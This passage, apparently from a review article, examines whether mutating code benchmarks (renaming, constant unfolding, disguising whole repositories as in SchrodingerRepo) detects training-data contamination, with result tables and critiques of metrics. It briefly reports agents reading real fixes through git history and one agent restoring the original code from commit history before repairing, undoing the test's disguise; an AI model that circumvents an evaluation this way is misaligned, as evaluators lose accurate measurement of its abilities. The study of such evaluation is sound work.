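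The experiments used five mutation operators: renaming with numbered names, renaming with random strings, constant unfolding, loop conversion and adding always-true conditions. They also tested three combinations of three operators each. They covered ten models from 2024 and four datasets, CRUXEval, Avatar, CodeNet and TransCoder. In the last three, a model translates a program from Python to Java and tests check the translation. Each model gave five answers per item.

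Constant unfolding shows how small a disruptive change can be. This variant, here with readable names, checks whether a string contains only digits:

```
def only_digits(text):
    size = len(text)
    pos = 3 + -3
    while pos < size and text[pos].isdigit():
        pos += 66 + -65
    return pos == size
```

The variant replaces the 0 and 1 in the original with sums. For the string "1", GPT-4o mini correctly predicted True on the original but wrongly predicted False on the variant.

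The table gives Pass@1 on CRUXEval, in per cent. The last three columns are the combinations.

| Model | Original | Numbered names | Constants | Loops, constants, names | Conditions, constants, names | Conditions, loops, constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 65.8 | 63.9 | 46.7 | 45.9 | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.6 | 51.8 | 34.5 | 31.3 | 42.2 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.2 | 51.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 40.9 | 37.6 |
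| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 | 30.1 | 21.8 | 15.9 | 23.3 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 65.5 | 63.6 | 40.3 | 37.3 | 47.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 58.3 | 57.3 | 39.2 | 33.9 | 47.7 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 45.7 | 43.8 | 26.6 | 31.6 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 33.1 | 12.4 | 21.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 28.4 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 33.8 | 24.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 20.1 | 32.5 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 30.0 | 25.3 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 20.1 | 25.2 |

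Replacing names in the code with numbered ones lowered the scores of seven of the ten models by only one to two percentage points. The exceptions were the three StarCoder2 models, which had not been trained to follow instructions and whose scores Guan and colleagues consider more prone to chance. Constant unfolding lowered every model's score by 9 to 25 points. Loop conversion had a moderate effect, lowering DeepSeek V3's score from 65.8% to 58.0%, for example. Adding always-true conditions usually had a small effect.

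Some of the differences printed in the paper do not match its scores, which are safer to rely on. For instance, the paper lists GPT-4o mini as losing 3.9 points under always-true conditions, but the model's score rose from 53.6% to 54.7%.

On CodeNet, the combinations did more damage:

| Model | Original | Numbered names | Constants | Loops, constants, names | Conditions, constants, names | Conditions, loops, constants |
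|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.7 | 96.7 | 87.0 | 78.9 | 89.7 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.2 | 92.2 | 72.5 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 79.8 | 74.3 | 43.2 | 74.4 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7 | 64.0 | 43.7 | 25.0 | 30.1 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 92.7 | 92.8 | 74.3 | 58.2 | 63.7 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 86.3 | 86.2 | 71.7 | 58.9 | 69.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 84.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 | 40.7 | 73.6 | 40.2 |
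| StarCoder2 15B | 58.6 | 55.2 | 41.0 | 32.9 | 56.3 | 25.1 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 43.0 | 41.1 | 26.2 | 18.2 | 35.1 | 16.3 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 50.7 | 43.9 | 30.1 | 19.3 | 43.0 | 19.3 |

The small Llama model had the largest fall, about 51 points, under the last combination. The largest fall on CRUXEval was 28 points. The falls on Avatar and TransCoder were broadly similar, though a few single operators produced gains.

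Guan and colleagues argue that mutation can also make a benchmark useful again once it has become too easy to distinguish between strong models. On the original CodeNet, DeepSeek V3 led GPT-4o mini by only 4.5 points. Constant unfolding widened that lead to 14.5 points, but left the gap on CRUXEval unchanged at 12.2 points. Mutation may spread scores out mainly where scores on the original test were close to the maximum, and any harder test would do that too.

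### Different programs before and after

Each original score covers the whole benchmark, while each mutated score covers only the programs the operator could change. This difference hardly matters for renaming on CRUXEval, because the operator changed nearly all the functions. Constant unfolding, however, changed only 455 of the 800 functions. If functions that contain numbers are harder, the score on those 455 would have been lower even without the rewrite.

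A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. DeepSeek V3 solved 65.8% of the originals, or about 526 of 800. If it solved 75% of the 345 functions that constant unfolding could not change, its original score on the other 455 would have been about 59%, and the real fall would be 12 points instead of 19. The 75% is only an assumption, but Guan and colleagues could have shown the real fall by reporting the original scores on the same 455 functions.

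The scores for combined mutations suggest that the choice of programs affected the results. Every combination includes constant unfolding, so each should be at least as hard as constant unfolding alone. Yet DeepSeek V3 scored 46.7% on CRUXEval with only the constants rewritten and 52.2% when the tool also rewrote names and conditions. Six other models also improved. Numbered names and pointless tests are unlikely to have made the programs easier, so the combination probably covered an easier set of programs.

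This also bears on the paper's most striking result, the change in rankings. On the original CodeNet, the three Qwen2.5-Coder models ranked in order of size, with the 32-billion-parameter model first. When the tool rewrote loops, constants and names, the 14B model scored higher than the 32B model. When it rewrote conditions instead of loops, the order reversed completely, with the 7B model at 73.6%, the 14B at 69.9% and the 32B at 63.7%.

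The first change is too small to mean anything. All ten scores for that combination correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 280, which suggests 56 programs with five answers each. If so, the 14B model's lead, 58.9% to 58.2%, is only two answers. The complete reversal is more interesting, but the scores suggest only 93 programs. Each model's score would then have a standard error of about five points, so a ten-point gap between the smallest and largest models could still be partly luck. The third combination kept the original order, as did all three combinations on CRUXEval.

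Guan and colleagues suggest contamination as a reason for the reversal. The CodeNet benchmark appeared in January 2024, and Qwen's developers finished collecting training data that February, so the models could have seen it. All three presumably trained on much the same data, so contamination would explain the new order only if the larger models memorised more of the benchmark, as Li and colleagues suspected in their own study. The CodeNet results do not test this directly.

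### Contaminating a model on purpose

Guan and colleagues also tested a model that they knew had trained on the benchmark. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, on CRUXEval for 20 passes through the dataset. They then compared it with the model before fine-tuning, on the original benchmark and on the three combinations of operators.

Fine-tuning roughly tripled the model's score on the originals. The fine-tuned model scored lower on the variants, and fine-tuning made almost no difference on those that combined loops, constants and random names. A developer who had trained on the published benchmark would therefore have gained almost nothing on that version. This is the paper's strongest evidence for mutation because both versions of the model were tested on the same variants. Any difficulty added by the rewriting applied to both, and the choice of programs affected both equally.

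The other two combinations removed less of the gain. Guan and colleagues describe the mutated benchmarks overall as "moderately affected" by the fine-tuning, so some of what the model learned from the originals carried over to the variants. It is hard to tell why one combination worked so much better, because the combinations share operators. Only the best combination used random names, which may have helped, but it also differed from each of the others in a second operator.

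Results from one small model on one dataset are also weak evidence about large models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that sees 800 short functions 20 times may learn little beyond their exact text. A much larger model that sees the same functions a few times, along with discussions and edited copies, could learn the solutions in a more flexible form that it can still use when names change. Heavy fine-tuning can also damage a model's general ability. If that happened here, it would have lowered the scores on the variants and hidden some of the gain.

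*RustMizan* provides some support from a different task and language. Open models fine-tuned on its original Rust programs became much more accurate on those programs, but their accuracy dropped significantly on the mutated ones.

### What the falls are supposed to mean

Guan and colleagues conclude that published benchmarks overstate how well models reason about code, and that the new rankings may correct errors caused by contamination. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) also altered CRUXEval programs, sometimes in ways that could change the right answer. Scores fell even after edits meant to barely change the work of tracing the program, which the paper calls "a particularly strong indication of memorization effects".

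More direct support comes from De Koning and colleagues, who rewrote buggy code from Defects4J and GitBug-Java. They compared each drop in performance with how familiar the code was to the model, as measured by negative log-likelihood. For three open models, performance tended to fall further on more familiar code, with small to medium correlations. If the rewrites had only made every program a little harder, there would be no obvious reason for performance to fall further on the familiar ones.

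Others dispute that a lower score on a rewritten benchmark shows memorisation. Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) point out in *DyCodeEval* that the new items may be harder. If so, the drop would overstate memorisation, and only a comparison that controls for difficulty, like the fine-tuning test, can rule that out. The drop could also understate memorisation, because a model that has seen the original items may do better on the variants too. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), training on reworded versions of test items raised scores on the items themselves.

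## Rewriting whole repositories for coding agents

In SWE-bench Verified, the model works as an agent on a whole project. A program called a scaffold runs the model's commands and returns their output until the model submits a repair. A tool that disguises the project has to maintain the disguise in every exchange.

Names cause much of the difficulty. Django's `QuerySet` class, which represents a database query, appears in the file that defines it, in every file that imports it, and in the documentation and tests. When the agent lists directories, searches for words or runs its own short programs, it may find an original name that the rewriting tool missed. The agent's repair must also work in the original code, because the benchmark's tests use the original names.

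Even if rewriting makes the current files unrecognizable, the project's version history remains. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the public containers for SWE-bench Pro still held changes that developers made after the date of the task. An agent could read the real fix with `git show`, even if its model had never trained on the project.

### Four levels of disguise

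Chen and colleagues, whose recall test found signs of leakage in most SWE-bench Verified tasks, built SchrodingerRepo to deal with these problems. In each evaluation run, it generates a new version of the repository from a seed and shows it to the agent. Evaluators can use its four levels of rewriting together or one at a time.

At Level 1, a language model paraphrases and reorders the bug report and drops details that do not affect the task. A second model checks that no requirement is missing, and a human engineer reviews the result.

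Level 2 renames the project's classes, functions, variables and files. The tool collects their names from the syntax trees and discards those that belong to Python or outside libraries. It then splits the remaining names into words and replaces each word with the same substitute everywhere. For example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in every other name that contains it. The tool keeps the original capitalization and underscores, so the new names still look like ordinary Python.

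The files themselves keep their original names. A translator sits between the agent and the repository and swaps names in both directions. Suppose that the mapping also turns the directory `django/db` into `working_repository/storage_engine`. When the agent types

```
grep -rn LedgerSuite working_repository/storage_engine
```

the translator runs

```
grep -rn QuerySet django/db
```

and puts the substitute names into the output before the agent sees it. It leaves the command itself alone and changes only arguments and embedded code that contain project names. It also keeps a record of the substitutions it has made in the session and reverses only those, which lowers the risk of altering a word that the agent introduced itself. Some commands must still be hard to translate. A search for `Led.*te` matches `LedgerSuite`, for example, but has no obvious counterpart among the real names.

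Level 3 changes the order of functions, classes and methods within a file. Some orders would break the program, as in this small example:

```
def default_size():
    return 10

def make_box(size=default_size()):
    return [0] * size

def describe(box):
    return "box of " + str(len(box))
```

Python evaluates the default value of `size` when it reaches the definition of `make_box`, so `default_size` must be defined first. `describe` can go anywhere, which leaves three valid orders out of six. SchrodingerRepo represents these constraints as a graph, with an arrow between two definitions if one needs the other to exist already. It then picks at random from the orders that satisfy all the constraints. A call inside a function's body adds no arrow, because Python looks up the name only when the function runs.

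In Level 4, a language model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, including the bug. Unlike the name mapping, Levels 3 and 4 change the files themselves. Chen and colleagues applied them only to files that the reference repair changes, because rewriting and testing whole repositories would have taken too many resources.

### Accepting variants and grading repairs

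SchrodingerRepo keeps a reordered or rewritten repository only if the hidden tests of existing behaviour still pass and the tests for the bug still fail. Human reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks for each level and confirmed that the variants posed the same problem.

A rewrite can meet the second condition and still be faulty, because a test can fail for more than one reason. If the rewrite introduced a new fault that only the tests for the bug would reveal, those tests would fail as required, but an agent that correctly repaired the original bug would get no credit. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another altered version of SWE-bench Verified, guards against this by also applying the reference repair and the alterations together and checking that the tests for the bug then pass.

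For grading, SchrodingerRepo ignores any patch the agent prints and compares the repository's final files with the originals. If *b* is a file's original content and *r* its final content, the submission consists of Diff(*b*, *r*) for every file in which the two differ. The substitute names do not appear in the submission because the real files never contained them. Reordered and rewritten code remains, so a one-line repair may become a patch that moves half a file. This does not affect the test results, but it would make it harder to tell whether a model had reproduced the published patch.

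### Results on SWE-bench Verified

Chen and colleagues ran four low-cost or older models with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that lets a model run shell commands. They made three variants of each task with different seeds and averaged the scores. They ran Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage in the recall test. The table gives Pass@1 in per cent.

| Model | Original | Report reworded | Names mapped | Definitions reordered | Code rewritten | All four levels |
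|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

Name mapping caused most of the drop in scores. By itself it lowered DeepSeek's score as much as all four levels together, and it accounted for 7.4 of the 8.4 points GPT 5.1 lost. GPT-5.4-mini lost 6.4 points with the new names and a further 4.8 when the other levels were added. Rewording the report did not change either GPT model's score. The modest effects of reordering and rewriting are harder to judge because those levels changed only a few files in each project, while name mapping applied to the whole project.

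Gemini's score fell the most, by 14.4 points, as one would expect if leakage were responsible. But its relative loss of 25% on the most heavily leaked tasks was close to GPT-5.4-mini's loss of 24% on the whole benchmark. Without Gemini's results on the other 200 tasks, it is impossible to tell whether leakage made its fall larger.

All four models also worked longer. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 to 100 actions per task, and the text it had to read grew from about 1.0 to 3.7 million tokens. Chen and colleagues classified 83.6% of DeepSeek's extra actions and 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's as exploration, which meant moving around the project, searching it, reading files or running small experiments. The rest were editing and testing.

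In one task from Django, the agent submitted the same patch for the original and disguised repositories, but it took 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised version, close to the limit of 250. Django automatically gives some classes a method called `get_FOO_display`, where FOO is the name of a field, and the bug was that this method overwrote a version the programmer had written. In the original repository, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in the directory for database models and found the faulty code almost at once. In the disguised version, the method was called `render_%s_label` and the familiar directories were gone, so the agent listed files and searched the source and the tests. It also went on checking related code after it had found the right place.

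Chen and colleagues conclude that agents that explore more cope better with rewritten repositories, because DeepSeek took the most actions and lost the fewest points of the three models they ran on the full benchmark. But Gemini, which they tested on a different selection of tasks, explored about as much as DeepSeek and lost more than twice as many points.

The same rewriting had a similar effect on SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about how repositories work. On 144 questions about three projects, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, and it took 18% more actions. DeepSeek's score fell only from 73.0 to 72.4, but it took 43% more actions.

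The mapping removes less familiarity if a model can work out the old names. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three open models could restore the names in 51 recent Java projects after standard tools had replaced them with meaningless ones such as `a` and `g`. Even in the best setting, the models recovered only 16.4% of the names exactly, though some wrong guesses were close in meaning, such as `getResource` for `getURL`. Models may do better on Django, which they have seen far more often. But `LedgerSuite` looks like a real name, so it gives a model less evidence that anything was renamed.

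### Newer tasks as a control

As with rewritten functions, a lower score might only mean that the disguised code is harder to work with. `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a database query, and it would slow down even a programmer who had never heard of Django. The translator might also get some commands wrong. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks, all newer than the model, from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent bugs. The model scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise. If the disguise made repairs harder in general, the score should have fallen here too.

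That figure corresponds to only 19 solved tasks, so it is weak evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its score, and the same relative loss here would have been four or five tasks. Agents' results vary between runs, as *SWE-rebench* (2025) warns. Suppose that this model had an even chance of solving 20 of the 110 tasks and was certain to solve or fail each of the others. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about three tasks, and chance would hide a real loss of four or five roughly one time in ten. A fall of 11.2 points, as on SWE-bench Verified, would have meant twelve fewer solved tasks, which chance would be much less likely to hide. But a model that solves only 19 tasks is probably solving the easiest ones, where unhelpful names may matter least.

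The amount of work the agent does is better evidence than its score. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions and read about 3.6 times as much text. On the newer tasks, it took 8% more actions and read 22% more text. Poor names and a clumsy translator would have caused trouble on both sets of tasks, so they probably don't explain most of the extra exploration on SWE-bench Verified.

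The control does not show that the model had memorised the older repairs, because the two benchmarks also draw on different projects, and those in SWE-bench Verified are few and well known. Chen and colleagues report that on the newer tasks, too, the extra work was greater in popular, long-established repositories. Since those bugs were new, the model must have been missing its knowledge of the project rather than a remembered answer. The control also used only one model, and DeepSeek, which scored higher, would have been a more sensitive test.

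### Other altered versions of SWE-bench

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, made smaller changes and measured their effect more carefully. They picked 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and wrote 14 operators, most of them already used on single functions, such as rewriting loops, negating conditions and inserting dead code. They renamed only local variables, so classes, files and directories stayed recognisable. Each variant used three operators chosen at random.

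For every task, an agent made 20 attempts on the original and one attempt on each of 20 variants. The reason for using so many variants is that a result can vary in two ways. Some variants are harder than others, and an agent may also succeed or fail by luck on the same variant. Write σ² for the variance between variants and ν for the average variance due to luck. With R attempts in total and K attempts per variant, the variance of the estimated success rate is

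(Kσ² + ν) / R.

If σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.15, then 20 variants with one attempt each give a variance of 0.0095, while four variants with five attempts each give 0.0175. Both use 20 attempts, so it is always better to try a new variant than to repeat an old one.

The researchers tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in two scaffolds on both benchmarks, for a total of 16 combinations. The success rate dropped in 13 of them, but only six of the drops were statistically significant. The largest drop was 6.7 points, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. The ranking of models also depended on the scaffold. Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 with OpenCode, a richer scaffold. These losses are mostly smaller than those Chen and colleagues found, which fits their result that project-wide names matter most, though the models and tasks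 also differ.

Some agents noticed the changes and undid them. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 saw in the commit history that the latest commit had introduced the odd code, and restored the earlier version before making its repair. Two of the operators plant decoys, which are pieces of dead code containing words from the bug report. Agents reset the repository so often when there were many decoys that Mahmud and colleagues limited each decoy to ten files. If an agent can undo a variant with one command, the model is tested on the original code. This would be a bigger problem for SchrodingerRepo, which reorders and rewrites only files that need repair, so an agent that listed the altered files would also learn where the bug was.

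Other failures had little to do with familiarity with the project. A Kimi model attributed a test failure to a piece of text that one of the operators had split in two, and submitted a wrong patch without investigating further. A model that had never seen the project could have made the same mistake.

*RepoMirage* deliberately makes the tasks harder. Its operators route each import through a chain of four extra files, hide the file that needs repair behind a folder with the same name and surround it with faulty copies, and move constants into separate data files. The program behaves as before, but repairing it now requires reading more than one file. Across eight models, the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and agents opened an average of 13.2 files, up from 4.8. Li, Zhang and colleagues present the result as evidence of weak reasoning across files, not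 of contamination. It also shows how far scores can fall when a rewrite preserves behaviour but makes the task harder.

### Knowing a popular library

Much of the knowledge that name mapping takes away from an agent is ordinary familiarity with a project, such as knowing where Django keeps its database code. A company hiring a Django developer would count that familiarity as a qualification. Having already seen the fix for the bug being tested is different, but name mapping removes both advantages.

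*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a coding task models can complete from their knowledge of a library. The task was to update two small web applications to a new version of Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data. The models had no access to the applications' files, so they had to rely on the task description and what they remembered. In 32 of 36 trials, they passed the same 53 of 79 tests. The team then replaced the library's names, so that Pydantic became "valirex" and its `BaseModel` class became `RexBase`. With the new names, models from seven families passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 trials.

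Remembering the library's names thus accounted for 29 passed tests. A programmer who knew Pydantic well would also have failed those tests without seeing the new names, so the drop does not show weak reasoning. Models can get the information they lack by reading. On four invented libraries, no model completed any update without the files, but when Mohammadi and colleagues put the rules and source code in the prompt, 299 of 300 trials met at least nine of the 12 requirements. This matches the Django case, in which the agent found the same repair after much more reading.

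Whether to count library knowledge as contamination therefore depends on what the score is meant to predict. For work on Django itself, the original score is more relevant if the model was not trained on the particular repairs. For a company's private code, which is not in any public model's training data, the score on disguised repositories is probably a better predictor, although private projects usually have better names than disguised ones such as `LedgerSuite`.

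Remembering a particular answer is harder to defend as a skill than general knowledge of a library. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) gave models Stack Overflow questions about repositories, and some replies reproduced the accepted answers almost word for word. Model developers have begun to treat such cases separately. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for problems that its Opus 4.7 model seemed to have memorised, and left them out of its headline scores. This screening does not exclude problems that a model solves with general knowledge of the library.

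To separate a model's knowledge of a library from its memory of specific repairs, evaluators need to compare bugs within one project. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) found that models could name the faulty file from the bug report alone in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but in at most 53% of tasks from repositories outside SWE-bench. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that differences in the projects and the quality of the reports could also explain the gap, since human reviewers had selected SWE-bench Verified tasks for clear descriptions. It repeats the test with comparable bugs from the same repositories. Evaluators could use the same design for mutation by disguising Django once and testing a model on both old Django bugs and bugs reported after its training. Scores should fall on both sets because the model can use less of its library knowledge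 and has to work with awkward names. A larger drop on the old bugs would suggest that the model had remembered their repairs.

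## The case that rewriting leaves the contamination in place

Mutation keeps the correct answer to every item. This makes a benchmark easy to refresh, but it is also a reason to doubt the refresh, because a model that learned an answer in training still has the right one.

Suppose a benchmark item asks for the output of a function that counts the pairs of numbers adding up to 10, given the list [4, 6, 5, 5]. The answer is 2. A model trained on this item may have stored little more than its exact text, in which case new names and a different loop could well make it answer wrongly. But it may have learned what the function counts, or that a question about this list has the answer 2. Operators that rewrite the function change neither what it counts nor the list. Training on many such items may also have made the model better at short Python puzzles it never saw. A refresh can remove only the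 part of the gain from training on the benchmark that depends on the original text.

Early evidence suggested that much of the gain from contamination does not depend on seeing the exact wording of the test questions. Yang and colleagues trained models on rephrased test questions, and these models matched GPT-4 on HumanEval and two prose benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school arithmetic).

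### Comparing results question by question

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 strategies for updating a contaminated benchmark. They first criticised two common ways of judging an update. One counts the update as a success if a contaminated model scores lower on the new questions, but we can't tell how large the drop should be without the model's score from before the contamination. The other checks whether the contaminated model's score on the new questions matches the clean model's score on the old ones, but the scores can match even when the two models answered different questions correctly.

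Sun and colleagues compare the results on each question instead. For a model M and a benchmark D with n questions, R(M, D) is the list of n results, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The normalised Hamming distance H between two such lists is the share of positions where they differ. Write Mᴰ for the model after training on D, and Dˢ for the benchmark after an update S. Then

Fidelity(S) = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, Dˢ))

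Resistance(S) = 1 − H(R(M, Dˢ), R(Mᴰ, Dˢ)).

Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result before and after the update. Contamination resistance is the share of updated questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result. An unchanged benchmark has a fidelity of 1 but may have poor resistance. Replacing arithmetic problems with history questions would give high resistance, but the test would no longer measure arithmetic.

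An invented example with ten questions shows how the older methods can mislead:

| Model and questions | Results on questions 1 to 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original questions | 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 5 |
| Contaminated model, original questions | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 9 |
| Clean model, updated questions | 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 3 |
| Contaminated model, updated questions | 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 5 |

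The contaminated model's score drops from 9 to 5, which is what the clean model scored on the originals, so the update passes both of the older tests. But the update made questions 4 and 5 harder. The clean model answered them correctly only in their original form, so fidelity is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The contaminated model still correctly answers questions 6 and 7, which the clean model gets wrong, so resistance is also 0.8. These two errors cancel out in the contaminated model's total score. Without any update, the models differ on questions 6 to 9 and resistance is 0.6, so the update removed half of the contamination's effect.

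For tasks with partial scores, Sun and colleagues suggest replacing the Hamming distance with the Pearson correlation between the two lists. This would apply to many code benchmarks, where evaluators average several attempts per task. But a uniform shift does not affect the correlation. If contamination raised the success rate on every task by 20 points, the correlation would stay at 1 and the update would look perfectly resistant. The average absolute difference between the two lists would detect the shift.

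### Twenty strategies on five prose benchmarks

To measure resistance, Sun and colleagues needed clean models that they could contaminate themselves. They checked 14 open models for three signs of earlier exposure: whether a model gave suspiciously high probability to even the least predictable words of an item, whether it gave higher probability to the questions in their published order, and whether it could fill in a hidden wrong answer option. Dropping every model that showed any of these signs on any benchmark left ten, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. The screening was probably imperfect. Qwen2.5-3B failed because it could often supply the hidden options, but the 14B and 32B models of the same family passed, even though they presumably trained on similar data.

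The five benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA (whether models give truthful answers) and RepliQA (questions about fictional entities). RepliQA came out in December 2024, so none of the models could have been trained on it.

Sun and colleagues contaminated each model with each benchmark in two ways. In the mild recipe, the model saw every question three times, mixed with 20,000 unrelated training examples, as might happen through carelessness. In the intensive recipe, the model trained on the benchmark alone for three passes, as a developer might to cheat. They confirmed that scores rose in nearly all cases and that the models' general ability to predict text hardly changed.

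GPT-4o then rewrote the questions. Sixteen of the 20 strategies were supposed to preserve the meaning. Eleven of these were single edits, such as replacing words with synonyms, adding typing errors, translating the question or reordering the answer options. The other five combined several edits. One combination, ITD, puts a relevant scenario before the question, changes the sentence structure, replaces words and rewords the options. Another, MPA, does all of this and also adds wrong options and shuffles them. (The remaining four strategies changed the question itself, which raised resistance but lowered fidelity.)

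The table gives the contamination resistance of some of these strategies, averaged over the ten models, first under the mild recipe and then under the intensive one.

| Strategy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.923 / 0.870 | 0.882 / 0.852 | 0.794 / 0.687 | 0.748 / 0.737 | 0.709 / 0.597 |
| Synonyms | 0.924 / 0.902 | 0.888 / 0.859 | 0.794 / 0.680 | 0.748 / 0.742 | 0.773 / 0.688 |
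| Translation into Chinese | 0.911 / 0.880 | 0.880 / 0.855 | 0.784 / 0.691 | 0.744 / 0.750 | 0.966 / 0.959 |
| ITD | 0.937 / 0.917 | 0.899 / 0.877 | 0.829 / 0.742 | 0.768 / 0.771 | 0.801 / 0.727 |
| MPA | 0.921 / 0.912 | 0.901 / 0.889 | 0.834 / 0.725 | 0.762 / 0.761 | 0.871 / 0.803 |

Sun and colleagues present as their main finding that no meaning-preserving strategy was significantly better than no update on all five benchmarks. That standard is demanding, since four of the 16 strategies edit only multiple-choice questions and so could not have met it on GSM8K or RepliQA. With only ten models, a significance test can also miss a small but consistent effect. ITD had a higher average than no update in all ten columns of figures, so it probably helps a little. On MMLU, under the mild recipe, the share of results changed by contamination was 11.8% with no update and 10.1% with ITD.

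The heavier rewrites also changed the test. Replacing words with synonyms gave a fidelity above 0.9 on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, but MPA's fidelity was only about 0.7. In one TruthfulQA item, "At what age can you vote?" became a question about voting in the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

### What the resistance scores depend on

Resistance depends partly on how many questions the clean model solves. If contamination only turns wrong answers into right ones, resistance is 1 minus the gain in accuracy. When the clean model solves 90% of the questions, resistance therefore cannot fall below 0.9, however badly the benchmark has leaked. This makes resistance scores hard to compare across benchmarks, and an easy benchmark leaves little room for an update to show any benefit.

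RepliQA is at the other extreme. Yi-1.5-34B gained 92.9 points there under the intensive recipe, so it can have answered no more than 7.1% of the questions correctly before. This is expected, because the models apparently had to answer questions about fictional entities without the documents that describe them. A clean model that fails nearly every question will also fail nearly every translated question, so fidelity will be high even if the translation is poor.

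This makes the large gain from translation difficult to interpret. Perhaps the models had associated the answers with English names and phrases and could not retrieve them in Chinese. If so, the result is encouraging for renaming in code. But a translation that made the questions unanswerable would also produce high resistance, because the clean and contaminated models would both fail. Fidelity normally exposes such an update, but not when the clean model was already failing. On the other four benchmarks, translation into Chinese barely changed resistance.

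The scores also include changes unrelated to leaked answers. On GSM8K, the mild recipe raised accuracy by an average of 11.5 points but changed 25.2% of the results, so about 18 questions in 100 went from wrong to right and about seven went from right to wrong. Fine-tuning makes a model answer somewhat differently in general, and rewriting the questions can't prevent that. A model fine-tuned only on the unrelated examples would have shown how many results change without a leak.

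The main limitation here is that none of the five benchmarks contains programs. Some edits have rough counterparts in code. Synonyms resemble new variable names, an irrelevant opening sentence resembles dead code, and shuffled options resemble reordered definitions. But someone who remembers that the Sun influences the formation of waves can recognise the right option under almost any wording. A model asked what a rewritten function returns has to trace the code unless it recalls the answer, and a few new names and loops may do more to prevent that recall. The fine-tuning test by Guan and colleagues, in which one of three combinations of operators removed nearly all the gain, is consistent with this difference. However, they reported only Pass@1 for whole sets of items, so neither fidelity nor resistance can be calculated from their results.

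### Leaked questions and their paraphrases

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) directly measured how much of a model's gain from a leaked question carries over to a version it has never seen. They fine-tuned four models from different families on the published wording of 100 GSM8K problems, and repeated the training with four seeds. They tested the models on those problems and on paraphrases with the same numbers, facts and answers.

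Compared with problems that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on the paraphrases. About 76% of the gain therefore carried over to the paraphrases, though the 95% interval is wide, at 50% to 113%. (A figure above 100% would mean that the leak helped more with the paraphrases than with the wording the model had trained on.) An evaluator who saw a contaminated model lose only six points on reworded questions might wrongly conclude that it had barely been exposed to the leaked problems.

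In a separate experiment on ARC-Challenge, Opoku and Banahene rewrote the questions but not the answer options, so a model that had memorised the text of the right option could still pick it out. Output-prediction items in CRUXEval have a similar weakness, because the variant keeps the original input and answer. If a model has learned to associate the two, rewriting the function may not help. An evaluator could change the input and run the program to get a new answer, but that goes beyond mutation.

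### Semantic duplicates in an open training set

These experiments deliberately added benchmark questions to training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (February 2026, later revised), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for benchmark content that was already in training data. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item, even though the text is different.

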